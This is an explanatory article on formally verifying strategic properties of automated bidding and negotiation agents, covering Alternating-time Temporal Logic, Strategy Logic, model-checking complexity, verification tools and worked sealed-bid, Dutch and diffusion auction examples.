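# Formal verification of strategic properties in automated bidding and negotiation agents

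## Auctions, bargaining and what a proof about agents says

Many firms now let software agents bid, bargain or set prices for them. An agent here is a program that chooses actions on behalf of an owner with interests of its own. Other people may want proof of how the agent will behave. A regulator may ask whether it will help to hold prices up, and a rival bidder may ask whether it can safely bid what the good is worth to it in the auction. Formal verification tries to supply such proof mathematically, with a computer carrying out or checking the steps. Engineers have used it mainly on hardware and safety-critical software. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2018) reports that Intel has relied on it since the mid-1990s, after the company had to recall a Pentium chip that got some divisions wrong. It also describes proofs about the software of automated commuter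 railways, which show that no two trains occupy the same place at the same time.

The firm itself has reasons to want a proof. Under the UK guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is as responsible for what its agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent, and breaches of consumer law can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out four British regulators' account of how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On pricing, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned in *AI and collusion* (2026) that a traditional audit of an algorithm "might not be enough", and suggested stress-testing the prompts of systems built on language models. A stress test covers only the situations tried, whereas a proof, where one can be obtained, covers every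 situation in the model of the system.

Some of these uses are not yet available. Services that automate all or part of a purchase had not reached the French market when the country's competition authority published its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes a near future in which a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent over a used bicycle without checking with the buyer. Before launching agents of this kind, Anthropic was consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

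### Games, types and strategies

In economics, a game is any situation in which several parties each choose an action and the result for each depends on the choices of all. Two cafés on one street are in a game when they set the price of a coffee, because each one's takings depend on what the other charges. Auctions and many forms of bargaining are games with a written set of rules, called a mechanism, that determines what the participants may do, who gets what and who pays what.

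Suppose the buyer in the bicycle sale would pay at most 200 euros. That figure is the buyer's type, the term for an agent's private information, which is usually how much it values the good. The buyer's utility is value minus payment, and Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues use the same definition for auctions in *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design*. Buying at 150 euros gives a utility of 50, buying at 230 gives minus 30, and walking away gives 0.

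A strategy is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation it can distinguish. If the seller answers only yes or no, "offer 120, add 10 after each refusal, stop after 200" is a strategy for the buyer. The buyer cannot see the lowest price the seller would accept, so the buyer's strategy cannot depend on it. A sale at 150 is an outcome rather than a strategy, and many different strategies could have produced it.

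A dominant strategy is at least as good as any other, whatever the other agents do. In a majority vote between two candidates, voting for the preferred one is dominant, because a single vote either changes nothing or tips the result in that candidate's favour. With three or more candidates and a first-past-the-post count, it is no longer dominant. Wooldridge, Agotnes and colleagues (2007), in *Logic for Automated Mechanism Design*, note that a voter whose favourite has little chance can sometimes gain by voting for somebody else.

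A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, because a lone driver who moves to the left only risks a crash. Everyone driving on the left is another. Neither side is dominant, because the best choice depends on what the others do. A game can have several equilibria, and knowing that agents will reach one may not be enough to predict which. Two agents may also still be able to gain by changing their strategies together.

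### An auction with two bidders

In a simple auction, two bidders, A and B, compete for one good. Each values the good at 1, 2 or 3 and knows only its own value. Each submits a sealed bid of 1, 2 or 3. The highest bid wins, ties go to A, and the loser pays nothing. The winner pays its own bid under the first-price rule and the other bidder's bid under the second-price rule.

In one round of play, A has value 3 and B has value 2, and each bids its value, so A wins. Under the first-price rule, A pays 3 and has a utility of 3 − 3 = 0. Under the second-price rule, A pays 2 and has a utility of 3 − 2 = 1. B's utility is 0 either way.

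This auction has nine pairs of values and nine pairs of bids, so there are 81 possible rounds under each payment rule. A strategy assigns one of three bids to each of three possible values, so each bidder has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strategies.

### Model checking

Model checking automatically and exhaustively tests whether a finite model satisfies a formula. The analyst first builds the model, which lists the positions the system can be in and, for every combination of moves, the position that comes next. The small auction has one starting position for each pair of values. Each starting position leads to nine final positions, one for each pair of bids, and each final position records who won and who paid what. Real auctions let each bidder choose from far more than three bids, so an analyst has to shrink them first. Sometimes this loses nothing. Kerber and colleagues mention proofs about real numbers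 in which only the order of two quantities matters, so three cases (greater, smaller, equal) can stand in for infinitely many values.

The analyst then writes the property as a formula. One of the examples that Kerber and colleagues give is that every losing bidder pays nothing:

∀i (¬wins(i) → pay(i) = 0)

In words, for every bidder i, if i does not win, i pays zero. The checker finds that this formula holds in all 81 final positions of the small auction and reports success. If the formula had failed in any position, the checker would have returned that case as a counterexample. For example, when given the claim that the winner of the second-price auction always pays less than it bid, the checker finds a round in which both bid 2, A wins the tie, and A pays 2. A counterexample is much more useful than a bare "no" because anyone can replay the round by hand.

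The computation needed for exhaustive search grows quickly. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Dima and Jamroga, 2022) maps every possible state of an election in which a coercer tries to bribe or threaten voters. With one voter there are 15 states, and with two there are more than 200. Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Coq, in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks it, avoid listing states and can handle richer statements, including statements about probabilities. However, as Maubert and colleagues observe, the work is no longer fully automatic.

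A positive answer is also only as good as the model. Dima and Jamroga write that verification can sometimes show that requirements hold under the assumptions, and that it is useful partly because it exposes hidden assumptions. Wooldridge and colleagues found one while modelling a simple vote between two agents. The informal description did not specify whether the agents could see each other's votes, but the modelling language required a decision, and their code made the votes visible. This did not affect the result in their example, but making bids visible in a sealed-bid auction would change the game.

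Economists also use "verification" to mean an auctioneer's power, in some mechanisms, to check by audit or inspection whether a bidder reported its value truthfully. Formal verification is a way of proving properties of a mechanism or an agent, and it requires no access to any bidder's accounts.

### Why one run is not enough

Suppose the log of the small auction shows that A had value 3 and bid 3, so it bid truthfully in that round. A is a truthful bidder only if it would also have bid its value when that value was 1 or 2. To check whether truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for A, someone has to compare the true bid with the two alternatives for each of A's three values and each of B's three possible bids. That makes 18 comparisons, and nearly all of them concern rounds that nobody played.

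The gap between what a log records and what a program would do can matter most when the log looks uneventful. A seller's program may contain an instruction to answer any rival's price cut with a long price war. If rivals expect this and never cut their prices, the war never happens and the instruction never shows up in sales records, although it may be why prices are at their current level.

Collecting more runs helps with some questions, but even a complete list of possible outcomes can leave a strategic question open. Ordinary temporal logics, the languages engineers usually use to state properties for model checking, can express that something happens on every run or on some run. Wooldridge and colleagues point out that these logics cannot express that agents 1 and 2 can keep a system out of failure whatever agents 3 and 4 do. For example, two voters might choose between options p and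 q. Under a consensus rule, they get the option they agree on, and if they disagree the system picks p or q arbitrarily. Under a dictator rule, the first voter's choice always wins. Both rules have runs ending in p and runs ending in q, so "p is possible" and "p is not inevitable" are true of both. Yet the first voter can force p only under the dictator rule, because under the consensus rule the second voter may vote q and the system may then pick q. Distinguishing the two rules requires checking whether one agent has a choice that works against every choice by the rest.

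### Rules, programs and joint behaviour

People who ask for a proof about agents may want quite different claims proved, and a proof of one is easily mistaken for a proof of another.

A proof can be about a mechanism's rules. A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting one's true type is a dominant strategy for every agent, and this property doesn't depend on who bids. Formal methods have also had some application to the rules of real trading venues. Kerber and colleagues describe how a start-up called Aesthetic Integration won a competition run by the bank UBS in 2015. The company wrote formal definitions of a UBS dark pool (a private trading venue that hides orders from the public) and of the regulations that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had found the venue to be breaking. Without needing any information about the traders, its software confirmed the breach and found a defect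 in how the venue ranked orders. The ranking was not transitive, so one order could rank ahead of a second and the second ahead of a third without the first ranking ahead of the third.

A proof can instead be about one agent's program, for example that it never bids above its owner's limit, or that it always bids the owner's true value. Strategy-proof rules don't guarantee truthful bidding, since a badly written agent may misreport its value even where honesty would have served it best. An agent may also bid truthfully under rules that aren't strategy-proof, where doing so does its owner no good. In the first-price round above, A bid its true value, won the good and gained nothing.

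A proof can also cover the joint behaviour of several agents. Suppose two web shops use programs that both start at 10 euros and then charge whatever the other shop charged the day before. Tested alone against a shop that charges 6, either program drops to 6 the next day, which looks like healthy competition. When the two programs run against each other, both stay at 10 indefinitely. Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition, but examining one program alone would not have revealed the behaviour. This has some practical relevance because the agents of two competing firms may well come from the same supplier. The Autorité de la concurrence put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the global AI agents market at more than 84% in May 2026.

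Wooldridge and colleagues' model of the consensus vote shows how the three kinds of result fit into one framework. It has a separate module for each voter and another for the rules. The voters' modules permit either vote, so anything the checker proves is true of the rules however the voters behave. If an analyst replaced one voter's module with the code of a particular agent, the result would be about that agent under those rules. If both voters' modules were replaced, it would be about that pair of agents under the rules.

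### From the 2003 proposal to agent protocols

Work on checking economic mechanisms in this way began around 2003, when Marc Pauly and Michael Wooldridge published "Logic for Mechanism Design – A Manifesto". They started from Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), a language from the late 1990s for stating what a coalition can force whatever the others do. They specified voting procedures in ATL and checked them with existing software. They recommended auctions as a test case, complex enough to show that verification is useful and simple enough for it to be feasible. In a passage that Maubert and colleagues quote, they also called preferences, strategies and equilibrium notions "inadequately represented" in the logics of the time. The survey by Wooldridge and colleagues four years later covered extensions for incomplete information and preferences. In the same year, Krishnendu Chatterjee,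 Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced Strategy Logic, which has variables that stand for strategies, so a formula can express equilibrium or dominance directly. Other researchers later extended it, some to handle private information and others to handle numerical values such as payments. The manifesto had left open whether any one logic would become the standard. Maubert and colleagues combined the two extensions and argued that Strategy Logic is a good candidate for a general-purpose logic of mechanism design.

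Meanwhile, the software industry began to build channels through which AI agents transact, including message protocols such as A2A (Agent2Agent). By October 2026 there were enough of them that the trade outlet PYMNTS published a glossary for merchants, *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026). That month PYMNTS also reported that Meta, Sierra, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others were developing an open standard for personal agents that deal with businesses, in *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). These standards concern how agents communicate. As Wooldridge and colleagues remarked in 2007, protocol designers typically worry about deadlock and the guaranteed receipt of messages, whereas the main difficulties in an economic mechanism come from participants who act in their own interest.

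## What a group of agents can force

In Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), the language for stating what a coalition can force, a coalition is any group of agents, from nobody to everybody. ATL formulas refer to a map of the game, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), call a concurrent game structure. It consists of:

- a fixed number of agents and a finite set of positions;
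- a finite set of basic facts, such as "A owns the good", with a record of which facts hold in each position;
- for every agent in every position, a list of at least one available move;
- a transition rule, which gives the next position for each position and each joint move (one move per agent).

All agents move at once. This also covers games in which agents take turns, because every agent except the one whose turn it is can have only one available move.

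An ATL formula has a coalition in double angle brackets followed by a goal. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p means that coalition C has a strategy to ensure that p eventually holds, and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G p means that C can keep p true forever. ATL has similar forms for "in the next position" and "until". More precisely, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p is true in a position if the members of C can choose strategies, one each, such that every run from that position in which they follow them reaches p. This must hold whatever the other agents do, even if they act against their own interests.

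If C contains all the agents, the formula means only that some run reaches p. If C is empty, it means every run reaches p. Ordinary temporal logics already cover those two extremes, and ATL adds the coalitions in between.

Sometimes one side cannot force a result and the other side cannot prevent it. Alur and colleagues give an example in which p holds in the next state exactly when two agents pick matching moves. Agent 1 cannot force p because agent 2 may pick a different move, and agent 2 cannot prevent p because agent 1 may match its move.

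### Working backwards from the goal

To check ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p, the algorithm starts at the goal and works back:

1. Put every position where p already holds into a set S.
2. Find every position from which C can force the next position into S. The members need a combination of moves that leads into S whatever moves the outsiders make.
3. Add those positions to S.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass adds nothing.

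The formula is true in exactly the positions that end up in S. The loop must stop because there are finitely many positions to add. If one ATL formula is nested inside another, the checker evaluates the inner one first and treats its result as a basic fact.

Maubert and colleagues model a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. Their example has two bidders, A and B, and the price goes from 1 to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. At each price, both choose to bid or wait. If both wait, the price drops. If one bids, that bidder gets the good at the current price. If both bid, a fixed order settles the tie, here in A's favour. If both wait at 0, the auction ends without a sale.

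This makes 13 positions for each pair of private values. Four are open (one per price), eight are final with A or B having bought at one of the four prices, and one is final with no sale. The goal is a sale at 1/3 or less.

| Pass | A and B together | A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The four positions with a sale at 1/3 or 0 | The same four |
| 1 | Adds "open at 1/3" and "open at 0": A bids | Adds the same two: A bids |
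| 2 | Adds "open at 2/3": both wait | Adds nothing |
| 3 | Adds "open at 1": both wait | |
| 4 | Adds nothing | |

The auction starts in "open at 1", so A and B together can force a cheap sale. The passes also yield the strategy, which is for both to wait twice and then for A to bid. A alone cannot force a cheap sale, because at 2/3 the good sells if A bids, and B may bid at that price if A waits.

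For "always" formulas, the computation starts from all positions where the fact holds and repeatedly deletes those from which the coalition cannot stay inside the set. For the claim that A can make sure B never wins, it starts from the nine of the 13 positions where B has not won. If ties go to A, it deletes none of the nine, because A can bid in any open position and win. If ties go to B, it deletes all four open positions in the first pass, because B can bid at the same moment as A and win. This claim therefore depends on the tie-breaking order, unlike the claim about cheap sales. Maubert and colleagues leave that order arbitrary.

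### Ability is not conduct

Because A and B are the only agents in the model, the result for them together shows only that some run ends in a cheap sale. Almost any auction without a high minimum price has such runs, since all the bidders can bid low or wait. If the model included a third bidder outside the coalition, the formula would be false, because that bidder could bid at 1. These results don't depend on how the bidders behave or what they want, so they are the same whether A values the good at 1 or at 0.

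A proof that bidders could hold the price down is therefore no evidence that they do. A low price is only weak evidence of collusion, because two bidders who each value the good at 1/3 would let the price fall that far without any understanding between them. Collusion depends on how bidders actually behave, which ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ does not describe.

### What agents can see and remember

So far the strategies could depend on everything in the current position, but real bidders do not know each other's values. For each agent, Maubert and colleagues add to the map a relation linking the positions that the agent cannot tell apart. In their Dutch auction, a bidder sees the price, who has the good, whether the auction has ended and its own value. A strategy must prescribe the same move in any two linked positions. Under the definition used in *PSTV* (Kamiński, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2026), it must also succeed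 from every position the agents cannot distinguish from the actual one.

A group of bidders can lose an ability when each knows only its own value. Suppose bidders A and B each have a value of either 1/3 or 2/3, and they want the good to sell at the lower of their values. If both know both values, they can ensure this by having A bid at 2/3 when both values are 2/3, and otherwise waiting for 1/3. If each knows only its own value, they cannot. When both values are 2/3, one of them has to bid at 2/3. If that is A, then A also bids at 2/3 when its own value is 2/3 and B's is 1/3, because it cannot tell the two cases apart, and the good sells for too much. The same argument applies to B.

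The plan works again if the model lets the bidders exchange their values before the auction opens and A still remembers B's message when the price reaches 2/3. Strategies therefore also differ in how much memory they use. A memoryless strategy depends only on what the agent sees now, while one with perfect recall can depend on everything the agent has seen so far.

Memory doesn't change what agents can force in ATL with full information, but it can in ATL*, which also allows combined goals such as "p again and again, and q again and again". *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two warehouse robots must pick the same loading bay to move a pallet, and must keep serving both bays forever. Without memory, the robots make the same choices each time they return to the staging point, so they cannot guarantee serving both bays. They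 can if they remember which bay they served last. Bidders who wanted to take turns winning a weekly auction would need the same one bit of memory.

### How hard the check is

How long a check takes depends heavily on these assumptions. *Don't Trust Your Agents, Verify Them*, by Ferrando and Malvone, collects the classifications below from the literature.

| Logic | Information | Memory | Complexity |
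|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | full | none or perfect recall | polynomial time |
| ATL | partial | none | polynomial time with an NP subroutine |
| ATL | partial | perfect recall | undecidable |
| ATL* | full or partial | none | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL* | full | perfect recall | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL* | partial | perfect recall | undecidable |

In the polynomial case, the time grows in proportion to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. But the number of transitions can be very large because, as Alur and colleagues note, the number of positions is typically exponential in the size of the system's description. With ten bidders instead of two, the four-price Dutch auction has 45 positions for each list of values and 1,024 joint moves in each position. If every bidder has three possible values, that comes to about 2.7 billion transitions.

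When agents have partial information and no memory, verification also requires a search over strategies. NP problems are those where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly for the hardest of them, called NP-complete. A bidder with three possible values faces 12 distinguishable open situations in the Dutch auction, so it has 2¹² = 4,096 memoryless strategies. With 100 prices and ten values, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Good tools avoid trying every strategy, but no known method does so in every case.

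A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with a manageable amount of memory, but it may take too long. The 2EXPTIME result looks worst because the time can grow as an exponential of an exponential in the length of the formula. For any fixed formula, Alur and colleagues show that the time is polynomial in the size of the game, so checking short goals may still be practical.

Undecidable means that no program can give the right answer for every model and formula, however long it runs. Alur and colleagues credited the undecidability result to unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Tiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, proved it formally by building game structures that imitate arbitrary programs. A checker that always worked could therefore determine whether any given program runs for ever, which is impossible.

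The result concerns coalitions whose members see different things, so it leaves room for many useful checks. For a single agent with partial information, Alur and colleagues show that the problem is solvable in exponential time, at least when agents take turns. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is also decidable for coalitions when the agents' observations form a hierarchy, with each agent seeing everything that the next one sees. An agent and a supervisor who reads all its logs could meet this condition, but two bidders with private values do not, because neither sees what the other knows. Verification is easier for such bidders if the auction must end. The Dutch auction lasts at most four rounds, so a program can in principle go through all of its finitely many histories. Sellers who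 reset their prices every day without a final date have no such limit.

### Tools and the models they have handled

Most current tools work with partial information and memoryless strategies. The widely used MCMAS checks models symbolically, storing a set of positions as a compact formula ("price at most 1/3") instead of a list. STV (StraTegic Verifier) lists the positions explicitly. VITAMIN, by Ferrando and Malvone, is a newer modular tool also intended for non-specialists. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) built a symbolic checker for ATL* that significantly outperformed explicit listing on synthetic benchmarks and a cybersecurity scenario.

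The clearest running times come from PSTV, the probabilistic branch of STV that Kamiński and colleagues presented in 2026. They tested it on voting models with a three-hour limit, using a server with 96 processors and 991 GB of memory. In the table, a "plain" claim is that the voter can ensure something for certain, and a "probabilistic" claim is that the voter can ensure it with at least a given probability.

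| Model | Positions | Plain check | Probabilistic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple voting, 4 voters | 8,461 | 4.90 s | 84.12 s |
| Simple voting, 5 voters | 66,855 | 81.52 s | 527.63 s |
| Simple voting, 6 voters | not built within 3 hours | – | – |
| vVote protocol, 2 voters | 39,028 | 1.05 s | 192.35 s |
| vVote protocol, 3 voters | 1,717,232 | 80.49 s | over 3 hours |

The number of positions in a model does not reliably indicate how long a check will take. The vVote model with three voters has about 25 times as many positions as the simple model with five, but the plain check took about as long on both. In every case that finished, the plain claim was false and the probabilistic one was true. In the simple model, for example, the voter cannot guarantee voting for candidate 2 and escaping punishment, but can do so with a probability of at least 40%. Claims about bidders with uncertain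 rivals are also likely to be probabilistic, and probabilistic claims take longer to check.

Larger models require approximation. Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, replaces the hard question of whether the coalition has a strategy with two easier ones. A yes to the first guarantees that it has a strategy, and a no to the second guarantees that it has none. Otherwise, the original question remains unanswered. Kurpiewski reports conclusive results on models with millions of positions that exact methods could not handle.

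Another approach is to look only for simple strategies, such as "if the price is 1/3 or less, bid; otherwise wait." A variant of ATL called NatATL considers only lists of such rules up to a set length. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) had a language model (Qwen3-32B) propose these strategies and VITAMIN check them. The combination gave the right outcome on 92% of 1,411 test cases. It took about 200 seconds on a model with 50 positions and a coalition of 11, while NatSTV, an existing tool that searches exhaustively, needed about 312 seconds for 12 positions and ran out of time at 14. A strategy that VITAMIN accepts is certain to work, but one may exist even if the language model fails to find it. Someone who wants to prove that a group of bidders cannot force an outcome can first run the ordinary ATL check, which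 the pipeline includes. If no strategy works, no simple one does either. If some strategy does work, ruling out the simple ones may still take an exhaustive search.

### Sellers who pay buyers to bring friends

The gap between checking a plan and finding one also appears in work on auctions. In a diffusion auction, sellers pay buyers to invite their friends, who may value the good more. In *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions*, Galimullin, Mittelmann and Perrussel (2025) designed logics for auctions where several sellers compete this way on the same social network.

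In one of their examples, two sellers each have one item and a budget of 1, which pays for one round of invitations. There are six buyers. Buyer b values the item at 4, buyer e at 3 and the others at 1, and winners pay their full value. If neither seller pays for invitations, neither reaches b or e, so each ends up with 2, its budget plus a sale at 1. If seller 1 pays buyer d, who knows e, and seller 2 pays buyer c, who knows b, they end up with 3 and 4 respectively. But seller 1 can get 4 by instead paying buyer a, who also knows b, because the tie-breaking rule assigns b to seller 1 when both sellers invite b. Paying d and c is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

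A computer can do this check in polynomial time if it can also work out who wins and who pays in polynomial time. It computes the result of the plan, then changes one seller's payment at a time and compares the results. Deciding whether the sellers can jointly reach a given goal through some sequence of payments is NP-complete, so it may take a very long search. If a group of sellers must succeed whatever its rivals do, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

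### What ATL leaves out

Galimullin and colleagues can write down an equilibrium check because their formulas name each seller's actual payment. ATL has no names for strategies. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p means that A has some strategy that ensures p eventually holds, but the rest of the formula can't refer to that strategy. Expressing that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium requires holding B's strategy fixed and comparing what A gets from each alternative. Dominance requires a similar comparison for every strategy B might use.

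Preferences are missing as well, but an analyst can partly make up for this by adding basic facts such as "A's utility is at least 1" and asking what A can guarantee. In the sealed-bid auction with values and bids of 1, 2 and 3, A can guarantee a utility of 0 and no more under both the first-price and the second-price rule, whatever its value. Yet bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy only under the second-price rule, so these guarantees don't capture the difference between the rules that matters most to a bidder.

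Several extensions fill part of the gap. Najib's logic adds long-run averages, so a formula can require one strategy both to meet a goal forever and to earn at least a given average amount per round. It can express that a group could beat a fixed payoff, but not that the group could beat the payoff from whatever the current strategies are. According to Maubert and colleagues, Francesco Belardinelli and Alessio Lomuscio used a first-order extension of ATL to model an English auction and verify properties related to manipulation and collusion. That extension still cannot express dominance, which is one reason Maubert and colleagues turned to Strategy Logic.

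## Auction rules under which bidding one's true value is best

Strategy Logic has names for strategies, which ATL lacks. The 2007 version covered two players who take turns. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extended it to any number of agents who move simultaneously.

Their logic adds two devices to an ordinary temporal logic. Quantifiers introduce strategies, so ∃x means "there is a strategy x" and ∀x means "for every strategy x". Bindings assign strategies to agents, so (A, x) means that A follows x. With two agents, ATL's ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p becomes

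∃x ∀y (A, x)(B, y) F p

The formula above means that A has a strategy x such that p eventually holds whatever strategy y B follows. The order of the quantifiers matters. In the game where p holds exactly when A's and B's moves match, the formula is false, but ∀y ∃x (A, x)(B, y) F p is true, because x can then depend on y. A formula can also bind both agents to the same strategy, as in (A, x)(B, x), which would describe two firms running the same bidding program.

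### Formulas whose values are amounts

Bidders care about how much they gain, so a logic for auctions needs numbers as well as truth values. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) gave formulas values between 0 and 1. Maubert and colleagues extended the scale down to −1 to represent negative amounts, and added private information. In the name of their logic, SLK[F], K stands for knowledge and F for the set of functions, such as sums and comparisons, that formulas may use.

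On this scale 1 means true and −1 means false, so amounts of money must be scaled to fit. In the small auction with values and bids of 1, 2 and 3, dividing them all by 3 is enough.

| Written | Meaning | How to compute the value |
|---|---|---|
| p | a basic quantity, such as the price | read it off the current position |
| ∃x φ | some strategy x achieves φ | the largest value of φ over all strategies x |
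| ∀x φ | every strategy x achieves φ | the smallest value of φ over all strategies x |
| (A, x) φ | φ when A follows x | the value of φ with A's strategy set to x |
| K_A φ | A knows φ | the smallest value of φ over the positions A cannot tell apart |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ≤ ψ | φ is at most ψ | 1 if so, −1 if not |
| F φ | eventually φ | the largest value of φ from now on |

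The full language also has "next", "until" and any other function the analyst puts into F. Each quantifier ranges only over strategies that its agent can follow given what the agent observes.

Treating "there is a strategy" as a maximum agrees with ordinary logic. If φ can only be true (1) or false (−1), its largest value is 1 exactly when at least one strategy makes it true. The maximum also works for amounts of money. Suppose A values the good at 3 in the first-price auction and B bids 1. A earns 2 by bidding 1, 1 by bidding 2, and 0 by bidding 3, so the value of "there is a strategy for A that earns u" is 2, or 2/3 after scaling.

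### Equilibrium, dominance and strategy-proofness as formulas

Maubert and colleagues represent a mechanism as a map with one starting position for each list of types. Types never change during play, every agent knows its own, and every play reaches a final position. The quantity *end* is 1 in final positions and −1 elsewhere, and u_A is A's utility. The expression F(end ∧ u_A) gives A's utility when the auction closes, because ∧ takes the smaller of the two values and F takes the largest result along the play. The smaller value is −1 before the close and u_A at the close.

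For two bidders, strategy x is dominant for A if this formula has value 1:

DS_A(x) = ∀x′ ∀y [ (A, x′)(B, y) F(end ∧ u_A) ≤ (A, x)(B, y) F(end ∧ u_A) ]

Here x′ is any alternative for A and y is anything B might do. The left side is what A earns from the alternative, and the right side is what it earns from x against the same y. For a Nash equilibrium, the rival's strategy stays fixed and both bidders have to pass:

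NE(x, y) = ∀x′ [ (A, x′)(B, y) F(end ∧ u_A) ≤ (A, x)(B, y) F(end ∧ u_A) ] ∧ ∀y′ [ (A, x)(B, y′) F(end ∧ u_B) ≤ (A, x)(B, y) F(end ∧ u_B) ]

Strategy-proofness can be expressed with the existing formulas DS_A and DS_B. Let t_A and t_B be the strategies in which A and B bid their true values. A sealed-bid auction in which the possible bids are the possible types is strategy-proof if DS_A(t_A) ∧ DS_B(t_B) has value 1 from every starting position.

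### The small auction, checked by hand

Testing the true bid against its alternatives takes 18 comparisons for each bidder, or 36 in all. The table shows what A earns when it values the good at 3, with ties going to A as before.

| B bids | First price: A bids 1, 2, 3 | Second price: A bids 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the second-price columns, the true bid of 3 is never worse for A than a lower one. When A's value is lower than 3, A can also bid too much. For example, if A values the good at 1 and B bids 2, A wins by bidding 3 but earns 1 − 2 = −1, while the true bid earns 0. The remaining cases work the same way, so under the second-price rule the true bid is never worse in any of the 36 comparisons.

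The first-price rule passes 31 checks and fails five. Four failures concern A and one concerns B, who has fewer chances to gain because it loses ties. The largest failure occurs when A values the good at 3 and B bids 1. A earns 0 by bidding its true value of 3, but 2 by bidding 1. The comparison in the dominance formula is then "2/3 ≤ 0", which has value −1. Because ∀ takes the smallest value, this case alone gives the whole formula the value −1, and the checker can return it as a counterexample.

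The true/false comparison doesn't measure how badly the rule fails. Bouyer and colleagues also show how to express the size of the best deviation, so that a formula's value measures how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium. If A values the item at 3, B values it at 2, and both bid truthfully under the first-price rule, B could not have done better, but A could have earned 1 more by bidding 2. A's regret is therefore 1, the amount it could have gained by choosing better, given its rival's bid.

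For the same two values, the first-price auction has three Nash equilibria, in which both bid 1, both bid 2 or both bid 3. A wins the tie each time and pays its bid. The second-price auction also has equilibria other than truthful bidding. If A bids 1 and B bids 3, B wins at a price of 1 and earns 1. A could win only by bidding 3, but it would then pay 3 and earn nothing. Neither bidder can gain by changing only its own bid, so this is an equilibrium even though the good goes to the bidder who values it less.

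### Other properties of a good auction

Maubert and colleagues also write down the other standard requirements. For every list of types, each one constrains the final result:

- Individual rationality: 0 ≤ u_a for every agent a, so nobody loses by taking part.
- Efficiency: the sum of the agents' values for the chosen allocation is as large as any allocation could make it.
- Budget balance: payments add up to exactly 0 (strong) or at least 0 (weak).

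If both bidders in the small auction are truthful, both price rules are individually rational, efficient and weakly budget-balanced. The rules differ in whether truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

For auctions in which bidders may shade their bids, Maubert and colleagues check whether, for each list of types, some equilibrium produces the result that the designer wants. This test is weak because one such equilibrium is enough. For example, one of their target rules gives the good to the bidder who values it most, at a price equal to that value. In the first-price auction where bidder A values the good at 3 and the other bidder values it at 2, the equilibrium in which both bid 3 meets this target. The auction therefore passes for that pair of values, even though A pays less than 3 in the other two equilibria. Rational verification can instead check whether a property holds in all equilibria.

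Maubert and colleagues use the knowledge operator K to encode a revenue benchmark, due to Jing Chen and Silvio Micali, that depends on what bidders know about one another. Each bidder's knowledge sets a minimum for the highest value any bidder places on the good, and the benchmark is the second-largest of these minimums. If A values the good at 3, B values it at 2, and each knows only its own value, the minimums are 3 and 2, so the benchmark is 2. If B also knows A's value, both minimums are 3 and the benchmark rises to 3. Chen and Micali designed an auction whose equilibrium revenue exceeds the benchmark minus a small amount.

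### The cost of checking

Checking SLK[F] formulas is PSPACE-complete if strategies are memoryless and the functions in F are not too hard to compute. The algorithm can try strategies one at a time, storing only the current one and the best value so far. Mittelmann (2022) notes in *Formally Reasoning about Strategies in Mechanisms* that memoryless strategies suit one-shot and English auctions but not a sequence of auctions in which bidders learn from earlier rounds. With perfect recall and private information, the problem is undecidable in general, as it already was for ATL.

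If agents have perfect recall and full information, checking a Strategy Logic formula against a model is decidable but can take extremely long. Mogavero and colleagues prove that the time is polynomial in the size of the model but non-elementary in the length of the formula. Each switch between "there is" and "for every" can add another exponential, so no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the running time. For formulas with a single goal, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL*. The formulas for dominance and equilibrium compare the results of two different plays, so they are not single-goal formulas.

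Strategy-proofness of a one-shot auction is much easier to verify, because the strategy to test, bidding one's true value, is already known. Even so, checking every case for n bidders with k possible values each takes n × kⁿ × (k − 1) comparisons, or about 10²³ for ten bidders and 100 values.

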